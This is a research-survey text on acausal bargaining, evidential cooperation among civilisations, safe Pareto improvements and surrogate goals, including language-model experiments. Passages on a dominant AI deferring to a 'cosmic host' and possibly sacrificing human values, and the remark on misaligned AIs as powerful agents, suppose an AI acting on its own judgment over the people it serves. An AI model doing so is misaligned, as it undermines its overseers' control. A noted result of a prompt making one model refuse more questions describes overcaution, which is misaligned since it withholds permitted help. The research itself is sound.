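Treutlein illustrates the bargaining approach with two agents, Alice and Bob, who can stand for two civilisations. Alice's region has 10 units of resources and Bob's has 5. Alice gets one unit of utility per unit of resources either of them spends on her aims. Bob's aims have diminishing returns, so s units spent on them in one region give him √(2s) units of utility.

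If Alice and Bob each pursue only their own aims, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. Both can do better if Alice spends a little on Bob's aims in her region and Bob spends a larger amount on Alice's aims in his. Nobody is pursuing Bob's aims in Alice's region, so the first unit spent on them there would give him 1.41, while the last unit he spends at home gives him only about 0.33.

The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains. Here that means maximising

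(Alice's utility − 10) × (Bob's utility − 3.16).

Bob gets the most from any given total spent on his aims when the two regions spend equal amounts. The product of their gains is largest when each region spends about 1.85 units on Bob's aims and the rest on Alice's. Alice then gains 1.31 and Bob gains 0.68.

A rule by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky makes each party's gain proportional to the most it could gain. Alice would gain 5 if both regions served only her, and Bob would gain 4.47 if both served only him. Under this rule, her gain should be about 1.12 times his, which moves part of the surplus from Alice to Bob.

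| Rule | Spent on Bob's aims in each region | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Weight on Bob if Alice's is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 in hers, 5 in his | 10 | 3.16 | – |
| Plain sum | 0.50 | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| Nash | 1.85 | 11.31 | 3.84 | 1.92 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2.02 | 10.96 | 4.02 | 2.01 |

The plain sum leaves Bob worse off than he would be with no agreement, so he would have no reason to accept it. Any weight on Bob between about 1.58 and 2.24 would benefit both parties.

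Details of a rule can matter as much as the choice between rules. Many economists calculate the most each party could gain by counting only outcomes the other party would accept. Alice could then gain at most 2.5 and Bob at most 1.31, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky split becomes almost identical to Nash's.

But Alice and Bob would lose very little by disagreeing about the rule. If Alice followed the Nash rule and Bob followed the version of Kalai–Smorodinsky in the table, she would get 11.13 and he would get 3.93, so both would still be better off than with no agreement. Even if each used the weight between 1.58 and 2.24 that most favoured their own side, she would get 11.25 and he would get 3.82. Each region's contribution is useful whatever the other region does, so mismatched terms lose only part of the gains.

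Choosing terms without communicating can sometimes leave one party with a loss. Treutlein describes a case in which each party can shift benefits between them one for one, and many combinations of choices would give each of them 1 unit. Suppose the first party takes 2 units for itself and leaves the second with −1, expecting the second to do the reverse. If the second instead gives each of them half a unit, the first ends up with 2.5 and the second with −0.5. Treutlein thinks such cases are unlikely in practice, because the trade-offs in both regions would have to match exactly.

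### Why Nash's rule might stand out

People who have to coordinate without talking often settle on an option that stands out, which game theorists call a Schelling point. Two friends who lose each other in a city might both go to the main railway station. Treutlein argues that the Nash solution could be a Schelling point for civilisations because it is the only rule that meets a few plausible conditions. It never leaves a party worse off than no agreement would, and no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. It treats the parties alike and does not depend on how we scale their utilities. The choice also stays the same if some of the rejected options disappear.

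The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also gives odd results when several parties have the same values. Suppose three civilisations are dividing a surplus, and two of them have identical values. The rule gives half the surplus to the aim those two share, as it would if only one of them held it. Nash's rule gives that aim two thirds.

Treutlein also found more than ten times as many papers on Nash's rule as on its rival, but admits that this may be because Nash is famous and his solution came first. Fame on Earth is little evidence of which rule aliens would choose. The rule's simplicity is better evidence, since many mathematicians might think of multiplying gains together, though what seems simple may depend on the mathematics a civilisation already knows.

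### Bargaining without knowing who is there

Alice and Bob know about each other, while a dominant AI would have only probabilities. Treutlein's full model has n civilisations, each of some type t, which determines what it values and what it can do for others. A civilisation knows its own type and gives a probability p(t′ | t) to any other civilisation being of type t′. If a civilisation of type t′ produces a(t′, t) units of utility for one of type t, the expected utility of a civilisation of type t is

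a(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) a(t′, t),

where the sum runs over all the types. The first term is what the civilisation does for itself. If n is very large this hardly matters, and nearly everything depends on what it believes about the others.

Treutlein then calculates how quickly the gains shrink as a civilisation becomes surer that the others share its values. There are two equally common types, and each believes that any other civilisation shares its own values with probability p. If utility grows with the square root of resources, the Nash solution increases each type's utility by a fraction

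√(1 − 2p(1 − p)) / p − 1.

If utility instead grows with the logarithm of resources, returns diminish faster and the gains last longer. The table gives the results of Treutlein's formulas for three values of p, with a billion units of resources in the logarithmic case.

| Chance that another civilisation shares one's values | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
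| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 75% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

Treutlein shows that doubt about whether others reason like us has the same effect as changing these probabilities. Suppose the two types are equally common, but civilisations of the other type are only a third as likely to be correlated cooperators, in line with Finnveden's guess about relative correlation. The 75% row then applies. The gain could be 5% or 30%, depending on how fast returns diminish, and there might be no gain for values without diminishing returns.

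The model also needs a notion of stability that suits evidential reasoning. In a Nash equilibrium, no party can do better by changing only its own choice, so when regions contribute separately, every party serves only itself. Treutlein instead uses dependency equilibria, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. A dependency equilibrium is a set of beliefs about what everyone will do, in which each party's choices may be evidence about the others'. Every choice a party might actually make must have at least as high an expected utility, conditional on being made, as any alternative.

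The number of parties can decide whether cooperating is the better choice. In one of Treutlein's examples, there are two equally common types of player. A cooperator gives 2 units to everyone, including itself, while a defector gives 3 units to itself and to others of its type, and nothing to anyone else. With only one other player, defecting is better even if the players' choices match perfectly, because it is worth 4.5 units on average and cooperating is worth 4. With ten other players and the same perfect match, cooperating is worth 22 and defecting is worth 18 on average.

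Treutlein proves that any outcome at least as good for everyone as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. The proof constructs beliefs under which a party that departs from the agreement should expect all the others to revert to acting selfishly. The Nash bargaining solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky split are therefore both dependency equilibria, but so are countless wasteful agreements. Evidential reasoning can support almost any mutually beneficial terms, but the AI cannot tell from it which terms the others have in mind.

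### Helping those who cannot help back

Cooperation based on similarity, unlike most ordinary cooperation, doesn't require that the people we help be able to help us. Oesterheld imagines six players in a circle, each of whom can either give $5 to the next player or keep $2. No player can repay the one who helped them. But if a player's giving raises the probability that the previous player gives by more than 40 percentage points, an evidential reasoner should give. In a repeated game, ordinary reciprocity would have to pass through every player in the circle, so one unreliable player could break it. The evidential argument depends only on the correlation between neighbours, however large the circle is.

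The same reasoning applies to a ladder, where each player can help only those further down. Someone who doesn't know their position probably has a player above them, so they should help those below. If everyone knows their position, the player at the top defects because nobody can help them. The second player foresees this and defects too, as does each player below in turn. Updateless players avoid this by choosing their policy as if they did not know their position.

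A dominant AI might be high on such a ladder. Perhaps it can infer the existence of civilisations in universes with very simple laws, whose inhabitants see no reason to believe in other universes. They would cooperate among themselves but never think of helping the AI. Oesterheld argues that it should help them anyway, because if it looks for reasons to leave out those who cannot repay it, that is evidence that more fortunate civilisations are looking for reasons to leave it out. It can safely exclude only agents who do not cooperate on these grounds, since every cooperator can exclude them without fear of being excluded in turn.

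### Norms instead of trades

Some writers doubt that civilisations would make individual trades. They expect civilisations to work out which norms nearly everyone would accept and follow those. This would take much less effort than simulating particular partners, who might be simulating the AI in return, and following a widely accepted norm would satisfy many civilisations at once.

Payor's lemma, a result in logic, shows how agents can agree on a norm without an endless regress of predictions. Let x be the statement that every civilisation keeps the norm. Each civilisation could adopt the rule "keep the norm if you can prove that, if x is provable, then x is true".

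1. If x is true, then "if x is provable, x is true" is trivially true as well. So anyone with a proof of x can also prove that conditional.
2. By the rule, once the conditional is provable, every civilisation keeps the norm. So if x is provable, x is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 have just proved the conditional.
4. By the rule, every civilisation keeps the norm.

The argument requires each civilisation to know that the others have adopted the rule. Programs that can read each other's code may be able to establish this, but distant civilisations can only infer it. The lemma also works for any norm, including a terrible one, so it leaves the choice of norm open, much as Treutlein's theorem leaves the choice of terms open.

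Supporters of this approach think that respect for boundaries is a good candidate norm. People in very different societies agree that one should ask before entering someone's home, and the equivalent for civilisations would be to ask before entering another's territory or filling it with copies of oneself. A dominant AI could apply this norm to any creatures within its own region and expect correlated civilisations to do the same in theirs. Supporters don't expect AIs to discover and obey such norms automatically, since people understand many good norms and still break them.

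One objection is that civilisations might prefer to merge their utility functions, as Oesterheld proposes, but merging needs norms too. The parties would have to decide whether to add utilities or multiply gains, and how to treat a party that had deliberately exaggerated its preferences to get a larger share. A more worrying objection is that most powerful agents may be misaligned AIs, in which case the most widely acceptable norms might have little to do with human kindness.

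Bostrom (2024) suggests in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that relevant norms may already exist. They would come from a cosmic host, meaning powerful agents whose preferences or agreements may form a normative structure for everyone else. He thinks we may have both moral and prudential reasons to build an AI that is a good cosmic citizen, conforming to such norms and contributing to the wider community. It might be selfish to care only about humans and other creatures from Earth, and arrogant to insist that our own norms prevail at all costs.

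Deferring to a host differs from adopting a compromise utility function, in which even weak parties can have substantial weight. Deference gives influence to whoever is powerful, and powerful agents need not be good. The prudential reason for deferring also applies only if the host can affect something the AI cares about. A host beyond the AI's reachable region could not invade, but it could treat other beings well or badly, and it might control a simulation the AI is living in.

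*What can we say about the cosmic host* asks whether the idea of a cosmic host is mostly unfalsifiable. It argues that Bostrom's view relies on assumptions that need better support, including that aliens are rational and expansionist and that advanced minds come to think alike. If those assumptions are wrong, an AI that deferred to its best guess about the host's norms could sacrifice human values to norms that nobody holds. The AI could reduce this risk by staying willing to learn about such norms while giving up little until it had good evidence that they exist.

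### Where agreement breaks down

All the bargaining rules measure gains from a default, the outcome the parties expect if they do not agree. With Alice and Bob, the default was that each served itself. But a party might improve its share by threatening something worse. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players get 3 each if they do not cooperate and 4 each under Nash's rule. One player can instead threaten an action that would leave it with 2 and its opponent with −3. If both accept this as the default, Nash's rule gives 4.75 to the player making the threat and 2.5 to its opponent, which is less than the 3 the opponent would have got without bargaining.

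Treutlein proves that such a coerced outcome can still be a dependency equilibrium, but expects threats to matter even less for ECL than for ordinary bargaining. Nobody makes an explicit threat in ECL, and rational agents should perhaps refuse to reward one. The right default is still unresolved.

A smaller group may also do better by leaving someone out. Suppose three civilisations each get 3 without cooperation, and two of them could get 5 each by helping one another. Nash's rule for all three gives those two 4.33 each and gives 5.67 to the third, which has little to offer them, so the two have a reason to form their own agreement. Treutlein proves that when regions contribute separately, there is always a stable outcome, meaning one that no group would gain by leaving, provided that a group considering leaving expects the others to respond in the least helpful way short of a threat. But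 in some cases every stable outcome leaves somebody worse off than if no one had cooperated. In one example, three civilisations get 5, 5 and 15 without cooperation. Cooperation among all three could give them 6, 6 and 17, but the first two can get 8 each by cooperating only with each other, which reduces the third to 5.

Leaving out the third civilisation conflicts with Oesterheld's advice not to exclude those who cannot repay. An updateless agent has some reason to follow that advice. If it did not know which of the three civilisations it would be, and could compare their utilities, it would expect a utility of about 9.7 from including everyone and 7 from the agreement between two. But an agent would leave the third out if it already knew it was one of the favoured two and thought its choice was evidence only about what others in that position would choose.

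Some values are hard to coordinate on even when everyone agrees on the weights. A civilisation might want at least one proof of a certain theorem to exist somewhere, and not care about further copies. Every region could then waste effort on the same proof, or each could leave it to the others. Oesterheld compares this to a game in which 20 people win a prize only if exactly five of them ask for it. If they are alike and cannot communicate, their best strategy is for each to ask with probability 1/4, which succeeds about 20% of the time. They could do better if they had numbered places on a list, because those with numbers 1 to 5 could ask, but distant civilisations have no such list.

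Treutlein also assumes that the parties start with the same probabilities about which types exist, and warns that the analysis might fail completely without this assumption. Two AIs that had each studied only their own region could reasonably disagree about which values are common, and so about how much weight each value deserves.

Alice and Bob could still trade despite such a disagreement because both kept helping. In acausal trade, a party that predicts unfair terms may refuse to help at all. If Alice insisted on Nash's split and Bob on Kalai and Smorodinsky's, and each preferred no agreement to accepting less, they would end up with 10 and 3.16, although both would have done better under either split.

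## Preventing costly bargaining failures with safe Pareto improvements and surrogate goals

Two parties who disagree about what is fair may still agree to make their disagreement less harmful. This is the aim of safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). Researchers designed them for parties who can communicate, make binding commitments and verify each other's, which civilisations that never meet cannot do.

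In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs, A and B, may both lock in a demand for 60% of a resource. For illustration, suppose the resource is worth 100 units and each AI can demand either 60 or 40. If both demand 40, they share the remaining 20. If both demand 60, they go to war and each gets −50. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 40 | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
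| A demands 60 | 60, 40 | −50, −50 |

Each AI could promise to drop its demand if the other turns out to have locked in 60 as well. But DiGiovanni points out that an AI known to back down encourages others to demand more, so both AIs may decide not to make the promise.

Now suppose that before making any demands, the AIs agree to settle a clash by a limited contest, which wastes part of the resource and leaves each of them with 20. The agreement changes only the bottom right cell of the table. If both AIs then make the same demands they would have made without it, neither can end up worse off. An AI that would have got 60 still gets 60, and each gains 70 units whenever they would have gone to war. They don't need to know how likely war was or agree on what is fair.

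Most of the difficulties with SPIs concern whether the demands really would stay the same.

### What makes the improvement safe

Let p be the list of strategies that the parties would originally have used, and P the set of all the lists they might have used. Let f be a transformation that replaces p with new strategies f(p). Then f is an SPI if

uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every party i and every p in P,

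where uᵢ is party i's payoff. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, add that some party must gain for some p, which excludes changes that do nothing.

An ordinary Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off than in one particular outcome, so the parties have to agree on what would have happened otherwise, which is often what they disagree about. If each AI expects the other to give way, each expects to get 60 units, and no division of 100 units will satisfy both. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) avoids this problem because it has to leave nobody worse off for every p.

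Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced SPIs with an example they call the Demand Game. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, want an oil-rich desert between them. Each appoints a commission of experts, led by Alice and Bob respectively, to choose its strategy. A commission can demand the desert or refrain, and it can raise an army or send only the country's leader. In each pair of payoffs, Aliceland's comes first.

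| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, leader | Refrain, leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, leader** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, leader** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country with an army can invade one without, so raising an army is better whatever the other country does. Both commissions will therefore raise one, which leaves only the four cells at the top left. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war in which each country loses 3.

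The countries can do better by telling their commissions to raise no army and to treat a clash between the two leaders as though it were worth −3. The commissions then face the same four pairs of payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices, with leaders in place of armies. But a clash between leaders is really worth 1 to each country, so whatever the commissions choose, each country gets either what it would have got anyway or 1 instead of −3.

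Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions ignore any strictly dominated option, meaning that some other option is better whatever the opponent does. They also assume that the commissions play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if we can turn one into the other by renaming the options, multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant. Both assumptions are mild, though the second could fail if a commission became bolder because it knew that no one would really die.

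Each country must also make its instructions conditional on the other giving the same ones, since a country without an army gets −5 against a country with one.

Neither country has to predict what the commissions will do. If the commissions played the game's symmetric equilibrium, in which each demands the desert a quarter of the time, there would be a war one time in 16. The SPI would then raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

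Sometimes one party can create an SPI alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots each choose between two projects and share a resource that the second robot manages. The first robot will steal from the resource if it can, so the second restricts access, which slows them both down. The first robot's owner can commit it to not stealing and adjust its rewards so that it still chooses between the projects as before. The second robot then has no reason to restrict access. The robots may still choose different projects, but neither owner is worse off.

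### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats by giving an agent an extra goal for others to threaten. Tobias Baumann's original post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, describes the extra goal as a honeypot. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives an everyday example in which Bob, a business owner, lets an AI agent make some of his decisions.

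1. Alice wants Bob to leave the local market. She tells his agent that if he stays, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses customers.
2. Before any threat arrives, Bob makes his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on the advertisements. He also makes sure that Alice can verify this.
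3. Alice can now threaten to burn $100. This threat costs her no more to carry out than the advertisements would, and the agent is just as likely to give in to it.
4. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she burns her money and Bob loses nothing.

If both threats cost Alice the same, she has no reason to prefer the surrogate threat, so DiGiovanni's version makes it slightly cheaper for her. The agent responds to a surrogate threat as it would to an ordinary threat that costs slightly more to carry out, a property DiGiovanni calls concession equivalence. If Alice suspects that the agent is only pretending to care about burned money, Bob can widen the gap to compensate her for that risk. With a cost ratio of 1.2, for example, a threat to burn $100 would influence the agent as much as a threat to spend $120 on advertisements.

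Bob could also make the agent a little less likely to give in to ordinary threats. But if Alice didn't notice the surrogate goal and threatened his business anyway, this change would affect how his agent handles a real threat, perhaps for the worse.

Apart from these small adjustments, the agent must give in to surrogate threats exactly as often as it would have to ordinary ones. If it gave in less often, Alice would go back to threatening Bob's business. If it gave in more often, she would have reason to threaten him more. A commitment never to give in would deprive Alice of her bargaining power, and she might disbelieve it and carry out a real threat. The surrogate goal leaves her as well off as before, so she has no reason to resist it.

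The costs are hard to match in practice, because Bob may not know how expensive each threat is for Alice. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, names this kind of private information as one of two key obstacles. A model in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) shows what a wrong guess could cost. Suppose that carrying out a threat costs the target T and the threatener C, and let k, between 0 and 1, measure how credible the threat is. If the target pays R to be left alone, it gains kT − R compared with no agreement, and the threatener gains kC + R. Nash's rule then sets the payment at

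R = k(T − C)/2.

The cheaper a threat is to carry out, the more the target pays. If the ordinary threat would cost Alice $100 to carry out and Bob chose a surrogate threat that would cost her $60, he would pay her $20 more for a fully credible threat. Bob wants the surrogate threat to be just attractive enough for Alice to switch to it, but he may have to guess how attractive that is.

### Renegotiating after a clash

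An agent can also make conflict less harmful without changing its goals, by committing in advance to renegotiate if bargaining fails. In DiGiovanni's example, A and B are negotiating over which values to give a new AI, and each submits a program to bargain on its behalf. A's program demands a half share, while B's demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands are incompatible, so B's program sets off the device.

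If both had used renegotiation programs, each would have made the same demand as before, found that the demands clashed, and proposed that both sides try to take over without doomsday devices. They would still have fought, but neither would have faced a doomsday device. Against a program that does not renegotiate, a renegotiation program does what it would have done originally.

Better replacements for war are possible. The parties could simulate the war and honour the result, or hold a lottery for a disputed territory, giving each side the same chance of winning as it would have in the war.

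The parties still have to choose the same replacement, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the SPI selection problem. The two AIs that could not divide 100 units might also disagree about whether a clash should leave A with 30 and B with 10 or the reverse. If each insisted on its own version, they would end up in the original conflict.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution, which they illustrate with two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's employer and 1 to the second's. Slot 2 is worth 1 to the first employer and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If each assistant is confident that the other will give way, they can end up insisting on different slots, in which case the meeting doesn't happen and both employers get 0.

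Suppose each assistant tells the other which outcomes it would accept in place of no meeting. The first can safely include slot 3, because it is worth 1 to the second employer, the same as if the second assistant had conceded completely and accepted slot 1. The second assistant therefore gains nothing by holding out for slot 3. If the first had offered a replacement worth 2 to each employer, the second would have done better by holding out than by conceding.

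In general, a party can offer any replacement that is no better for the other side than full concession, without rewarding the other side for being stubborn. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if each party extends its offers in this way, each gets at least what it would get in its least favourite efficient outcome, which is roughly what it would get by fully conceding. An outcome is efficient if no one can gain without someone else losing. That minimum is 1 for each employer. For the AIs demanding 40 or 60, it is 40 each, compared with −50 from war. If the AIs could demand the whole resource, it would be 0, which is still much better than war. The paper also shows that the parties cannot always expect to do better than this minimum.

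The proof requires several things of the parties:

- They can read each other's programs. In particular, each must be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to a different program, since otherwise it might fear exploitation. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals may need less transparency, because others could check the change of goal directly.
- They choose their programs independently. According to DiGiovanni, unpublished work suggests that the main argument survives without this assumption, but it needs more careful checking.
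- Each believes that the other will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that such punishment would be pointless, because the additional offers cannot harm the other side.

The belief about punishment may be too optimistic, because an agent might bargain harder against anyone known to use SPIs without examining their program in detail. Finnveden pointed out another problem. The program in the proof offers its replacement outcome to any opponent willing to renegotiate, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. DiGiovanni expects that making the offer conditional would solve this but has not confirmed it formally, so the guarantee is plausible but not yet secure.

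Even without a guarantee, agreeing on an SPI may be easier than agreeing on how to divide the resource. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention that a party could accept whichever SPI the other proposes, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. When the original conflict would be catastrophic, every such SPI may prevent the catastrophe, in which case the choice between them matters much less.

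### Why compare with the default?

An SPI in Oesterheld and Conitzer's original sense is certain to be at least as good as the default, but another option might be even better. Oesterheld later called this a gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and SPIs.

The SPI is guaranteed to do at least as well for Aliceland as leaving the commissions to play the original game, but Aliceland might do better by giving Alice a fixed order. In the Demand Game, it could order her to raise an army and demand the desert whatever happens, and make sure that Bob knew. Bob's best reply would be to refrain, which would give Aliceland 2, whereas it might get only 0 under the SPI.

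Oesterheld suggests adopting the surrogate goal first and only then considering other commitments. Suppose both countries have adopted the SPI, and Aliceland then orders Alice to demand the desert by sending the leader. The order is as effective as before, because Bob's commission treats a clash between leaders as if it were war. If Bobbesia has given the same order, the leaders clash and each country gets 1, a much less serious outcome than war.

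DiGiovanni and colleagues instead look for a transformation that improves on any strategies the parties might have used, including aggressive orders. If one exists, nobody needs to justify a particular default. But each party must want to adopt the transformation before it knows how the bargaining will go, so the assumptions about beliefs matter.

### Whether the demands stay the same

AIs might demand more once conflict does less damage, just as people may drive faster in safer cars. In the 60% example, let q be the chance that the other AI demands 60. Without an SPI, demanding 60 is worth 60(1 − q) − 50q and demanding 40 is worth 50(1 − q) + 40q, so demanding 60 is better only if q is below 10%. If an SPI turns a clash into the contest that leaves each AI with 20, demanding 60 is better whenever q is below a third.

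Suppose each AI demands 60 just often enough to make the other indifferent between its options.

| | Chance that each demands 60 | Chance of a clash | Each AI's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SPI | 10% | 1% | 49 |
| SPI, same demands | 10% | 1% | 49.7 |
| SPI, demands adjust | 33% | 11% | 46.7 |

The SPI helps a little if the demands stay the same, but if they adjust, clashes become 11 times as common and both AIs do worse than they would have without the SPI.

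Kovarik, whom DiGiovanni cites on this problem, objects that SPIs work fully as intended only if everyone otherwise behaves as though SPIs did not exist. For example, suppose bandits ambush a merchant's caravans. If the bandits are armed, each side gets 3 units when a caravan gives in and −2 when it resists, so the merchant tells the caravans to give in. Under an SPI, the bandits come unarmed, the caravans still give in, and each side gets 4. But a merchant who knows the bandits will be unarmed can tell the caravans to resist, which gives the merchant 9 and the bandits −1. Bandits who foresee this will keep their weapons, and both sides will continue to get 3.

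No one has to plan such a change. If clashes become less harmful, aggressive negotiators will tend to get better results, and their employers may keep hiring them without thinking about why. Repeated dealings could keep both sides at 4, because the bandits could threaten to bring back their weapons if the merchant stopped paying.

DiGiovanni proposes that parties should accept an SPI only from someone whose demands satisfy participation independence, meaning that the demands are the same as they would have been if the other party had refused the SPI. Joining an SPI with such an agent does not weaken a party's bargaining position. The merchant fails this test because the caravans would have given in to bandits who refused the SPI and stayed armed.

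Participation independence may not be enough. Suppose an AI expects nearly everyone to use SPIs and therefore demands 60% from everyone, including those who refuse to use them. Its demands do not depend on whether a particular party joins, so they satisfy participation independence. But if it had known in advance that this party would refuse, it would have demanded only 50%. When the two meet, they may fight a real war that would not have happened if the AI had never heard of SPIs.

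A stricter treatment of what the AI knows would rule this out. Under what DiGiovanni provisionally calls foreknowledge independence, an agent makes the same demands as it would if it had known, before setting them, that the other party would not join. DiGiovanni says some researchers consider this condition important, though the precise argument for it is unclear. Its clearest advantage is that it would prevent SPIs from increasing the risk of conflict with those who refuse them.

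The order of decisions affects whether an AI can meet this condition. An AI that already has a surrogate goal when it sets its demands would lose something if someone carried out a surrogate threat, so it has a reason to be careful. If it sets its demands first, expecting to adopt a surrogate goal later, it can be reckless because it expects never to suffer the consequences. Committing to demands early could therefore make others unwilling to accept an SPI later.

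Another drawback of surrogate goals is that an agent may spend resources protecting something worthless. For example, an agent as afraid of water pistols as of guns might campaign to ban water pistols. Renegotiation avoids this because it changes what the agent does after a clash without changing its goals. But any SPI could fail if a party refuses it in order to appear tough and get better terms next time.

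Another fair question is why people do not already use SPIs if they work so well. DiGiovanni mentions two possible precedents, though they differ from SPIs in important ways. One is single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies. The other is counting coup, the practice among Native Americans of the Great Plains of winning honour by touching an enemy in battle. AIs might keep to such arrangements more easily than people do if they could make firmer commitments and show others how they make decisions.

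### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues ran what they believe to be the first experiments on surrogate goals. They tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to an ordinary threat. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

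The team compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained GPT-3.5 to respond to surrogate threats as it, or in some versions GPT-4, had responded to ordinary ones.
- A three-step method asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response in a fresh conversation.
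- A variant of the three-step method used a model that the team had fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The three-step methods never show the surrogate threat to the model that decides whether to give in. If they did, the model might be less likely to give in, because refusing would lead to no real harm.

The researchers usually sampled 20 responses per scenario. They measured the squared difference between the probability that the model gave in to the ordinary threat before the change and the probability that it gave in to the surrogate threat afterwards. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, with the three-step method close behind, and the simple prompt did much worse. However, with the three-step method, GPT-3.5 refused to do the rewriting so often that the researchers obtained results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

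A surrogate goal should not make a model more likely to save money from burning when nobody has made a threat. The team tested this with 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn without any threat. The table gives rough estimates of how much each method changed the probability that a model would act to save the money.

| Method | Change when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | A little over 5 percentage points |
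| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Three-step method | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The three-step method also had little or no effect on general tests of ability. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus noticeably worse at some of them, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it did not affect GPT-4. Overall, the researchers favoured the three-step method.

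These models are now several generations old, and the team had to write special instructions to get useful behaviour from them. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which would make matching their responses trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The experiment also tested only the target of the threats, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it, and the scheme depends on this.

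More complicated situations would be harder to translate. If Alice attacked Bob's business with advertisements, his agent could run advertisements of its own, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response would be if she burned money instead. DiGiovanni's informal impression is that the models current in 2026 were mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, so newer models may need help with such questions.

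### Finding SPIs that others can check

Before parties can use an SPI, they have to find one. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) study how to use assumptions about how pairs of games correspond to infer that one game is always better than another. For instance, if we know how play in game X corresponds to play in game Y, and how play in Y corresponds to play in game Z, we can infer how play in X corresponds to play in Z. If the outcome in Z is always better for everyone than the corresponding outcome in X, Z is a safe improvement on X.

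With arbitrary assumptions, this problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method always solves it in polynomial time. But under most natural assumptions, including those used for the Demand Game, repeatedly applying a few simple rules finds every safe improvement that follows from them. An AI could therefore check a given set of games efficiently. Searching through all the instructions players could give their representatives remains difficult, and Oesterheld and Conitzer had earlier proved a version of that problem NP-complete.

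Surrogate goals also require others to verify what an agent cares about, which may be impossible if people make the decisions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for SPIs based on promises that others can check afterwards just by seeing what the parties did. A court could enforce such promises, or the parties might keep them to protect their reputations.

In one of their examples, two countries dispute part of a sea channel that melting ice has opened. If both announce a claim, each gets 2. If one sends its navy and the other only announces a claim, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. If both send their navies, each gets −10. If each country is confident of getting nearly 5, no single agreement can satisfy both, because the largest total available is 7.

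They can instead play what Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a token game. Each country secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper. They reveal the papers together and then carry out a plan they have already agreed for that combination. The plan turns each original payoff v into 0.6v + 2:

| What the countries write | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Both "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
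| "Navy" and "announcement" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The paper's table gives −5.5 for the last case, but the formula gives −4. The countries could achieve −4 by tossing a coin between joint control of the disputed waters and an actual naval war. They could achieve the other payoffs by randomising too, sometimes letting one country take the whole channel. The new game is isomorphic to the old one, so the countries should write down whatever they would otherwise have done. Neither is then worse off in any case than it would have been in the old game.

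Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider disarmament, in which the parties promise not to use certain options. Deciding whether disarmament can produce an SPI is NP-complete. If all the parties can credibly reveal what they would have done, they can jointly promise to act on that information. An SPI then exists whenever the original game, once dominated options are removed, could end in an outcome that is not Pareto-optimal.

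In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) tested how often SPIs exist. They generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine options per player, and compared several methods. Token games produced SPIs substantially more often, and with larger gains, when the players could also promise to destroy some of their own winnings or pay each other. Payments helped the most. Real conflicts may not resemble games with random payoffs, so the experiment is better evidence about which methods apply more widely than about how often real opponents could use them.

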